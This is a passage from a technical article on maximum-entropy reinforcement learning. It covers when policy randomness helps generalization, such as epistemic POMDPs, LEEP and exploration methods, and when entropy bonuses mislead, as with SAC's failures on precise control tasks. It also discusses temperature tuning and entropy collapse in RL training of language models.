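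This test is harder than one with random shifts, because the adversary can look for each policy's weak point. But the search may miss the worst shift, and is more likely to miss it against a stochastic policy, whose results vary between attempts. The MaxEnt policy's true worst case could therefore be somewhat worse than the one the test found.

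## Why might randomness help in environments never seen in training?

In the tests so far, an agent trained in one environment, which was then disturbed. Many agents instead train in a few environments and must then work in new ones of the same kind, like a robot that learned its job in ten buildings and starts work in an eleventh. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that such an agent may need randomness even if it can see everything and has no opponent.

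Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or it can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the map is the better choice, because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek through the windows, even though this was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

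### Uncertainty as hidden information

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot can't be sure from its training zoos how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over all the environments that fit what the agent saw in training. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from this distribution, and the agent isn't told which one.

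They call this an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent has failed to learn, rather than something its sensors miss. If the distribution is right, the agent's average return in this problem equals its expected return in the new environment. The aim is therefore to maximize the average return over the possible environments, whereas robust reinforcement learning maximizes the worst-case return.

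The theorem that some deterministic, memoryless policy is always optimal doesn't cover POMDPs. Suppose a robot without memory faces two closed doors, with a dock behind one of them. It gives the left door a probability of 0.6 and the right door 0.4. If it opens the wrong door, it comes back and chooses again. A robot that always opens the left door fails forever in 40% of episodes. If it opens the left door with probability x, it needs 1/x tries on average when the dock is on the left and 1/(1 − x) when it is on the right:

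average tries = 0.6/x + 0.4/(1 − x)

At the minimum, shifting a little probability between the doors makes no difference, so 0.6/x² = 0.4/(1 − x)². The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, which gives x = 0.55 here. Ghosh and colleagues derive this rule for any number of options.

| Rule | Episodes in which the robot finds the dock | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
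| Always left | 60% | 1 if it succeeds, otherwise endless |
| Left with probability 0.9 | All | 4.67 |
| Coin flip | All | 2.00 |
| Left with probability 0.55 | All | 1.98 |
| Left first, then right (needs memory) | All | 1.40 |

The square-root rule is only slightly better than a coin flip here, but it helps more when there are many options and their probabilities are very uneven. If one of ten options has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the rule takes 3.4 tries on average, while uniform guessing takes 10. This advantage depends on having more than one try, so a robot with a single guess should always open the left door.

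Ghosh and colleagues built a similar task from FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent guesses the category of a picture, loses a point for each wrong guess and continues with the same picture until it is right or has guessed 20 times. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit.

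Two variants did just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first failure, and the other worked through the categories from the most to the least likely. Both remembered at least that the first guess had failed, so the experiment shows how much repeating a mistake hurts performance but doesn't test the square-root rule for agents without memory.

### Why an entropy bonus may put randomness in the wrong places

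In one special case, maximum entropy (MaxEnt) training produces exactly the right randomness. A MaxEnt agent at temperature 1 that values the left door 0.2 points above the right one opens the left door with probability 0.55. This is ideal for a memoryless agent that believes the left door is correct with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.4. More generally, Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2019 that the MaxEnt policy for a single choice with rewards r is the best memoryless guessing policy for beliefs proportional to exp(2r). But the policy's randomness depends on differences in value, and ordinary training does not ensure that those differences match the agent's uncertainty about a new environment.

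Suppose a building has ten forks in a row, and the dock is at either the far left or the far right. A wrong turn anywhere sends the robot back to the start. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so it needs two attempts on average. If the robot also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later forks, it needs 5.2 attempts. At 30% it needs about 50. A deterministic robot never reaches the dock in half of the buildings.

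Ghosh and colleagues prove that with enough forks, a policy that keeps some minimum entropy in every state loses almost all of the best policy's advantage over random play. A useful policy has to be random where the agent is uncertain and decisive elsewhere.

Uncertainty can also favor a cautious action over a random choice. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another earns −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third always earns 0. The first two actions average −0.5, so an agent without memory should always take the third, even though it isn't the best action in either environment.

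### Randomising when policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues' method, linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP (LEEP), uses disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty. It draws several overlapping samples from the training levels and uses PPO to train one policy on each. To combine them, it takes the highest probability that any policy gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two policies both go left with probability 0.9, so does the combination. If one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.2, the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combination goes left 53% of the time. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combination, because the combination isn't guaranteed to do well if the policies differ too much.

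LEEP was tested on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The agent usually trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays new ones. Across five random seeds, LEEP with four policies scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. The PPO baseline had an entropy bonus, so these results favour randomness tied to disagreement over randomness from the bonus alone. When trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not.

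Some of the benefit came from having several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies instead of taking the highest probabilities gave worse results than LEEP.

### Exploring instead of acting at random

Random steps are a poor way to find the exit of a maze, so Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained a separate policy to explore. It earns reward for reaching screens that look unlike those it saw earlier in the episode, which approximates maximising state entropy. In Maze, the exploration policy's score fell by only 1.7% from training levels to new ones, while the score of a policy trained to reach the goal fell by 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration transfers better because it can't depend on where the rewards were in the training levels.

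Their full method, ExpGen, adds ten policies trained on the game's own reward. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a short, random number of steps. The table gives scores on new levels, averaged over ten runs, for agents trained for 25 million steps.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
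| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP looks much weaker here than in the original four games. In Miner and StarPilot it scored far below PPO on the training levels too, so it had failed to learn the games. It divides its experience among several policies, which may slow its learning, but doubling the training didn't fix the problem in Miner.

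An ablation in Maze, where a score of 10 means solving every level, separates the effect of exploration from that of randomness. ExpGen scored 8.2. When the agent took random actions during disagreements instead of exploring, it scored 6.2, not much above PPO's 5.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the exploration policy. That policy has a memory, so it can search systematically without any randomness, as a person can by keeping one hand on the wall while walking through a maze.

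Exploration doesn't help in every kind of new level. In BigFish, IDAAC, a method that makes the agent less sensitive to irrelevant details of a level, scored 18.5, three times as much as ExpGen, and combining the two did not improve the score further. In five games, ExpGen's researchers required only one policy to agree on an action, a condition that any action satisfies, so the agent in effect never explored. They also warn that exploring a new environment can be dangerous where one wrong action leads to disaster. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) describes an alternative to exploring, in which the agent estimates its own uncertainty and consults a small language model when it is unsure of its next action.

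Exploration during training can also help. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a five-by-five grid and then moved the starting square to another corner. An agent that took occasional random actions quickly learned the best route from the old start, but often did badly from the new one. An agent that got a bonus for actions it had seldom tried also learned the training task, and reliably found the best route from the new start because it had already learned about the rest of the grid.

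For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE, trains several networks to predict the whole distribution of future returns. Differences between the networks' predictions indicate uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning, while the spread within each prediction reflects chance. EDE adds a bonus only for the reducible uncertainty. On Procgen, its median score was almost three times that of the same base algorithm with ordinary exploration. Repeating a random action for several steps helped only slightly, and including both kinds of uncertainty in the bonus did much worse. EDE explores by picking the action with the highest sum of value and bonus, so these results are evidence for seeking out the unknown rather than for sampling actions.

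The same idea works with human teachers. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people demonstrate tasks while part of the picture was hidden from them, so that they had to search. The policy that learned to imitate them saw the full picture. A robot arm learned to insert square and star-shaped pegs and then tried two new shapes:

| What the demonstrators saw | Plus-shaped peg | Elliptical peg |
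|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate image noise | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy image noise | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked out | 100% | 96% |

With heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, so there was less to learn from them. In Maze, the researchers also checked whether the blindfolded demonstrations helped only because they were longer and so supplied more data. They trained another policy on ordinary demonstrations with the same total number of steps, and it still did worse on new levels.

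Their theory bounds the error that comes from seeing too few tasks by a term proportional to √(I/m), where I is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling m. The proof assumes a deterministic demonstrator who remembers what has happened, so it does not rely on randomness.

### Remembering what failed

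In the two-door example, remembering one failed guess cuts the average from 1.98 tries to 1.40. Memory also removes the need for randomness, because an optimal policy for a POMDP can be deterministic if it uses the whole history. The agent can then adapt within a single episode, unlike SMERL, which runs each stored policy for a whole episode.

A greedy policy with slightly wrong value estimates may loop through the same states, and even a very simple memory can help it avoid this. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) notes that random noise is a common remedy, but instead tests a deterministic agent that keeps a list of the states it has visited and moves to the best new one.

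An agent with memory won't necessarily learn to use it this way. Zisselman and colleagues added a memory to PPO in 2023, and it scored 5.4 on new mazes, compared with 5.6 without the memory. In another test they hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did no better than a random policy. It had learned to identify which training maze it was in and then follow the route it remembered, which is useless in a new maze.

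Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents to use memory under uncertainty, learning only from a fixed set of recordings. In their simplest example, there are two slot machines, and the recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time. A cautious agent always plays that machine. Their agent trains on many guesses about the other machine, so it tries the unknown machine early in a 100-step episode and then stays with whichever seems better. It loses a little reward if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also treats learning from fixed recordings as an epistemic POMDP, and has the agent plan at test time.

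On larger tasks, the value of memory varied. Without memory, the average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on four maze tasks with a four-legged robot. On one set of running tasks it fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on another it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. The difference may arise because the agent has more to find out during an episode in a maze than on a running track.

### Sampled and greedy actions on new levels

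A direct way to test the value of randomness is to compare sampling a trained stochastic policy's actions with always taking its most likely action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did this for 48 PPO policies without memory in eight Procgen games, and also tested purely random play. The table shows six of the games, with averages over six training runs per game.

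| Game | Random play, new levels | New levels, sampled / greedy | Training levels, sampled / greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 / 0.60 | 7.48 / 1.21 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 / 0.45 | 4.42 / 1.16 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 / 3.57 | 5.74 / 3.76 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 / 17.89 | 18.12 / 16.63 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 / 2.28 | 1.70 / 2.77 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 / 25.79 | 24.11 / 26.67 |

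In Miner, sampling scored five times as much as random play, while the greedy version of the same policy did worse than random play in every run. In FruitBot, greedy play did better than sampling in every run. In Heist, sampling scored six times as much as greedy play but no better than random play, so the policy had no measurable skill on new levels.

Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may repeat a failing path that random actions would eventually leave, like the robot that keeps opening the left door. Randomness may also help because several Procgen buttons have the same effect. This can split the probability of a good move between buttons, so that a greedy agent picks a worse move. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing didn't help, so this is less likely to be the main reason.

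The agents trained for only 8 million steps and most were still quite random, which favours sampling. Even after 25 million steps in Heist, greedy play still scored below random play on new levels, and sampling still only matched random play. The choice between sampling and greedy play also affects much of the published evidence on Procgen. Keshari examined the code of eleven earlier projects that test on new levels. All of them sample actions when they evaluate PPO and similar agents, nine without setting this explicitly in the evaluation code.

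Sampling helped more on training levels than on new ones in Miner (6.3 points versus 5.3) and Heist (3.3 versus 2.4). CoinRun was the only game where it helped more on new levels, and the difference was less than 0.2 points. Sampling should have helped more on new levels if novelty were the main reason it worked, so most of the benefit in these games seems to come from policies that had not finished learning and would have needed their randomness even if the levels had never changed.

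## When does entropy do harm, and how should its amount be set?

Randomness helps a partly trained policy recover from its mistakes, but it is dangerous where a single wrong action ends the episode. A low temperature makes such actions less likely. The entropy bonus can also do harm before any wrong action occurs, by steering the agent away from states that require precise actions.

### A bridge and a field

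A robot can cross a river by a narrow bridge or stay in an open field on its own side. In either place, it picks one of ten headings. On the bridge, one heading leads to a dock for a return of 10, and the other nine drop the robot into the water for a return of −20. In the field, every heading leads to another dock for a return of 8. The best policy is to cross the bridge and take the heading that leads to the dock.

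The soft value of each place is α log Σ exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. For the bridge this is almost exactly 10, because the nine bad headings add almost nothing to the sum. For the field it is 8 + α log 10, because the entropy bonus is largest when all ten headings are equally good. The field therefore has the higher soft value when α is above about 0.87.

| Temperature | Soft value of bridge | Soft value of field | Chance of choosing bridge | Average return, sampling | Return, most likely action |
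|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 9.15 | 0.85 | 9.69 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.30 | 0.42 | 8.85 | 8 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 12.61 | 0.21 | 8.43 | 8 |

At all three temperatures, the robot almost never falls once it is on the bridge, but it loses return because it goes there too seldom. Longer routes make the problem worse. If both routes required five such choices in a row, the field's bonus at temperature 1 would be 11.5, and even a field with a return of −1 would rank above the bridge.

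Zhang, Chang and Gao analyse this failure in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. Their example has continuous actions, for which more precise choices have lower entropy. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is below 1. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, the reward is 1 for numbers within 0.1 of zero and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. At temperature 1, the good state has a soft value of about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, which is lower than the bad state's −1 + log 2 = −0.31.

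SAC learned to go to the bad state almost every time, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good one. The exact MaxEnt policy would choose the bad state only 57% of the time. SAC probably chose it much more often because its Gaussian policy has a single peak.

More training or better exploration would not fix this, because the bad choice is optimal under the MaxEnt objective. Zhang, Chang and Gao prove that such traps can exist in any state of any task with continuous actions. Between the chosen state and each possible next state, they insert an intermediate state where one range of actions continues as before and another ends the episode. Its soft value is

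V = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two ranges. A wide enough dead end raises this value however poor its reward. By choosing the widths and rewards, they can give the MaxEnt policy any distribution over actions in the original state without changing the ordinary optimal policy. With traps in every state, the MaxEnt policy can have the same return as the worst policy in the original task. The theorem doesn't say how common such traps are, and a low enough temperature would disarm any particular one.

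### The quadrotor and other control tasks

Zhang, Chang and Gao compared SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. PPO did better on the three that demand precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a four-rotor drone along a line, and walking with a small four-legged robot. SAC did better on the other three: Hopper, swinging up and balancing a two-link arm, and getting around a wall.

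The quadrotor task had two versions. In the simple one, the experimenters held two rotors at zero thrust and the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch. SAC learned this version quickly. In the realistic version, the agent set the speed of each rotor separately, and SAC always failed, while PPO could succeed with the same dynamics and starting conditions. This contrast alone doesn't prove that entropy caused SAC's failure, because the realistic version is harder in several ways and the two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy.

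For more direct evidence, the team trained a second critic on SAC's stored experience, with no entropy in its targets, and compared the two critics at moments when a mistake would have serious consequences. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values were high over a broad range of actions, and SAC steered further off course. The entropy-free values were high only in a small region, where the vehicle would brake and steer back, and PPO had learned an action in that region. On the quadrotor, SAC gave too little upward thrust to resist gravity, while PPO increased the thrust of the back motor. SAC's data therefore contained enough information to find better actions, but the entropy term obscured it.

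The same distortion helped on other tasks. In one, a wall stood in front of the goal. PPO earned reward for approaching the goal, so its policy settled on the middle of the wall and became steadily less random, while SAC's soft values favored moving toward the ends of the wall. In Hopper, SAC leaned forward at a stage of training when the plain critic gave that move a low value, and leaning forward led to higher rewards later.

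The team also tested a remedy, SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two critics on several sampled actions in each state. In states where the critics differ too much, the policy learns from the plain critic. It still earns a bonus for the entropy of its current action, but not for later entropy. The table gives average returns, including those for soft Q-learning with and without the same remedy.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
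|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,082 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

SAC-AdaEnt changes little in SAC besides the effect of later entropy, so its improvement on the quadrotor is the best evidence that later entropy caused much of SAC's failure. On the vehicle, the gain is less certain because returns varied so much between runs. Zhang, Chang and Gao don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, since comparing the critics properly is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. It also measures the critics' agreement crudely, by cosine similarity. If one critic rates three actions −100, −101 and −102 and the other rates them in the opposite order, the similarity is still 0.9999.

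### Automatic tuning

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* lets the user choose a target entropy instead of a temperature. The agent maximises its ordinary return, subject to the condition that its average entropy is at least the target H̄. Without this condition a deterministic policy would be optimal, so the agent normally keeps just enough randomness to meet it. The temperature becomes the multiplier that enforces the condition, and the algorithm adjusts it in small steps to reduce

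J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H̄ ]

The slope of J is the policy's average entropy minus the target, so the temperature falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is less random.

At the two doors, an entropy target of 0.5 makes the robot go left 80% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.36. If every reward were ten times larger, the temperature would settle at 3.6 and the robot would behave as before. Automatic tuning therefore removes a serious weakness of the original SAC, whose policy became nearly uniform when Haarnoja and colleagues made the rewards small. In tests with five runs per task, it worked well on all the simulated benchmarks, whereas a fixed temperature had needed separate tuning for each. A real four-legged robot trained with automatic tuning also learned to walk in about two hours.

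The target sets the policy's average entropy over states, so the policy can still be random at the doors and precise on the ledge. But the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, as Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind Your Entropy*. For motor commands between −1 and 1, this corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in each dimension, regardless of how much precision the task needs.

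A bad entropy target can do as much harm as a bad temperature. If a task consisted only of the twenty-step ledge, a target of 0.5 would raise the temperature to 4.3. The robot would make the wrong move on 20% of steps and cross without a misstep 1.2% of the time. In Zhang, Chang and Gao's experiments, automatic tuning helped the vehicle, hurt the quadrotor and did not surpass PPO on the tasks that needed precision.

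Some recent methods make the entropy setting easier to interpret or limit its range. *SCQ* (2026) derives its entropy target from a chosen standard deviation of 0.1. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater robot to follow a pipeline, tunes the temperature automatically but keeps it at or above 0.018.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on where the algorithm measures entropy. Many policies draw a number from a Gaussian and squash it with tanh to keep it within the motor's range. A Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has plenty of entropy before squashing, but afterwards about 99% of its actions lie between 0.99 and 1. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) found that a bonus for the entropy of the executed actions kept PPO's mean away from the limits, but that direct penalties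 on the mean could also do this. On a simulated dog, one such penalty produced almost the same means as the entropy bonus, but the two policies had very different spreads and returns.

### Changing the temperature over time or by state

Zhan and colleagues object that automatic tuning shifts the critic's targets whenever the temperature changes. Only the average entropy across states has to meet the entropy target, so they overstate the problem when they say that tuning imposes the same entropy on every state. Their method trains separate critics for reward and future entropy, neither of which depends on the temperature. It adjusts the temperature to meet a budget for the total discounted entropy from each state onward.

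On a simulated humanoid, this raised the average return over five runs from 10,829 to 12,542. Lowering the entropy target alone added 626 points, the separate critics added 331 and the long-term budget added 756. The lower target averaged −340 per step over the robot's 17 action dimensions, instead of the usual −17. At −340, an ordinary Gaussian would have practically no randomness. Lowering the budget even further reduced the return to 11,747.

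SAC can also become unstable because it estimates entropy from single actions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Stabilization for Maximum Entropy Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that −log π(a|s) can be arbitrarily large for an unlikely action, even if its average is moderate. With a one-dimensional Gaussian, an action four standard deviations from the mean adds 8α more to the critic's target than the mean action does. Chen and colleagues gradually remove entropy from the critic's targets and add a second term to the policy's loss to smooth successive actions. They report faster learning and better final performance on simulated robots. But the second term penalises the policy for missing any good region, so if a robot faces a pillar, a Gaussian policy might spread over both sides and the pillar between them.

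Entropy in the critic's targets is not always a problem. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, kept every entropy term in multi-step targets, although earlier researchers had found these terms destabilising. Across about 27,000 training runs with randomly chosen settings, training on such targets from stored experience improved performance, most clearly in continuous control.

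*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) tested entropy bonuses in the policy and the critic, automatic tuning, and exploration that varied by state. The best choice depended on the task, but a simpler scheme generally worked well and was easier to tune. It used the same amount of exploration in every state and an entropy bonus only in the policy's loss.

### What robustness costs

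Exact MaxEnt policies cannot gain ordinary return from a higher temperature. Let G₁ and S₁ be the expected return and total entropy of the optimal policy at temperature α, and G₂ and S₂ those at a higher temperature β. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

G₁ + αS₁ ≥ G₂ + αS₂

G₂ + βS₂ ≥ G₁ + βS₁

Adding the two lines gives (β − α)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so raising the temperature never lowers the entropy, as Massiani and colleagues prove. The first line then gives G₁ − G₂ ≥ α(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so raising the temperature never increases the return. In practice, a higher temperature can still increase the return if it helps training find a better solution.

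In Massiani and colleagues' pendulum and Hopper tests, the temperatures that improved resistance to action noise also lowered the return when there were no disturbances. A high enough temperature can overcome any fixed penalty for failure, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature.

The bridge example shows why this conflict is hard to avoid. If the robot's motors replace its chosen heading with a wrong one with probability q, crossing the bridge returns 10 − 30q on average, so the field is the better choice once q exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. Preferring the field is therefore a sensible precaution for an unreliable robot but a mistake for a reliable one, and the entropy bonus does not depend on q.

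The temperature with the highest training return may be too low for robustness, as it was in the highway driving tests. Automatic tuning doesn't solve this, because the target entropy isn't based on the disturbances the agent will meet. Limiting the lost return, as Ashlag and colleagues did at 5%, makes the loss explicit but can rule out the precaution of always choosing the field, which reduces the return by 20%. If the user can anticipate the likely disturbances, testing several temperatures under them is safer.

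Lowering the temperature late in training is common and recovers some return, but Massiani and colleagues advise against it when robustness matters, because the agent ends up training for the low-temperature solution. Early entropy can still have a lasting effect, as it did for controllers that Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained with an entropy bonus that shrank to zero long before training ended.

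### Acting on the mean

In the original SAC experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues found that always taking the mean of the trained policy's action distribution generally gave a higher return than sampling from it. They caution that the mean does not necessarily maximize return, because the policy was also trained for entropy. In the bridge example, always taking the most likely action raises the return from 9.69 to 10 at temperature 0.5 by preventing occasional slips. At temperature 1 it lowers the return from 8.85 to 8, because entropy has reversed the ranking and made the field the most likely choice.

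Caution learned in training persists when a policy stops sampling and takes only its most likely actions, as the robots did in Massiani and colleagues' noise tests. They also prove that this switch can make a policy safer. Sampling always leaves some chance of a dangerous action, however large the penalty for failure, but the policy's most likely actions are all safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

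The agent does lose its alternatives, such as using the right door when boxes block the left corridor. It also loses the worst-case guarantee for changed rewards, because that guarantee depends on the entropy of the policy in use.

A policy's mean action can be bad even when every likely action is good. If a policy steers left or right of a pillar with equal probability, its mean action is to drive straight into the pillar. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching off a policy's randomness when the agent must keep certain costs within limits. Its theorems assume that returns and costs vary smoothly with the policy, so they don't cover sudden failures such as hitting the pillar.

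How actions are chosen at test time also affects comparisons between algorithms. Keshari points out that sampling tests the policy that was trained, while taking the most likely action tests a different policy unless the distribution is sharply peaked. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* tested SAC using its mean action but tested soft Q-learning with exploration noise, so part of SAC's higher final score may come from this difference in testing rather than from better learning.

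## Does the case carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is also a stochastic policy. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The dynamics are trivial because each action only adds a token to the text. Many of the robots in earlier experiments stopped sampling after training, but language models normally continue to sample, so asking the same question 100 times can produce 100 different answers.

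Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code with tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and computes an advantage for each:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

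If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

### Why one solution crowds out another

Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the updates favour whichever is already common. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. A group of eight answers contains an algebra solution 94% of the time and a geometry solution only 8% of the time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse a simple policy in which each option has its own adjustable score, or logit. One step of policy gradient with learning rate η changes the logit by

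η π(a|s) A(s,a)

Algebra's logit therefore rises 30 times as fast as geometry's. Geometry's share of the correct solutions shrinks with every step, and once algebra is common enough, geometry's probability falls too.

A MaxEnt agent would make two equally rewarded answers equally likely. Some RLVR systems instead penalise the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so algebra would stay 30 times as common as geometry. Many systems use neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty.

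### Uncertain tokens and different solutions

Researchers usually track token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over all positions in an answer. This average can be a poor guide to how many different solutions a model can produce. If a model chooses evenly between "so" and "therefore" at 100 places in a 1,000-token answer, the average rises by 0.069 nats, though the solution stays the same. An even choice between algebra and geometry, made once in the first sentence, adds only 0.0007 nats.

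*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Taricco recommends measuring variety by the meaning of whole answers, because answers can use different wording but the same strategy. Measures of wording and measures of meaning can rank methods differently. In one comparison, a method that rewards novel answers scored slightly lower than its rival on the variety of four-word sequences, 0.58 against 0.59, but higher on a measure of how widely the answers' meanings spread (*ExTra* (2026)).

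### How fast entropy disappears

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and code without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Token entropy dropped sharply in every run. On average, 73% of the total loss of entropy and 76% of the total gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The relation between entropy H and accuracy R on test problems fitted a simple curve:

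R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and a maximum of 50% at zero. For one model family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

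The curve fits the data closely, but entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, so the fit doesn't prove that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training data that the model didn't generate. When Cui and colleagues controlled entropy directly, they found no relation between its level and performance.

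Their explanation for the fall is firmer. For one variant of policy gradient, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), A(s,a) )

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only one leads to a correct answer. The covariance is 0.20 and entropy falls if that token is the likely one, but the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises if it is the unlikely one. A model that is already fairly good usually gives the better token a higher probability, so entropy mostly falls. A few tokens cause much of the drop. In one model's first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

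The collapse may have other causes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes it to random errors that accumulate over a long training run and distort the distribution the model is learning to match.

### Why a plain entropy bonus fails

The entropy bonus can only encourage a robot choosing between two doors to use both. A language model always has thousands of tokens that make no sense in the current sentence, and the bonus also rewards giving those tokens probability. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability from the sensible tokens to 100,000 others, spread evenly. This raises the entropy by 0.17 at every position, or 171 over a 1,000-token answer, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between algebra and geometry. With a coefficient of 0.01, the extra bonus would be worth 1.7, more than the reward for a correct answer. Yet the model would have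 only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a senseless one.

Cui and colleagues found the entropy bonus as hard to tune as this suggests. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly changed the entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept it stable, but the model did no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

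By contrast, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found that removing a KL penalty from the first stage of training a 104-billion-parameter model made entropy collapse and the reward eventually crash. This was partly because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities, and without the penalty this gap kept growing. They dropped the penalty in a later stage, when the gap was smaller.

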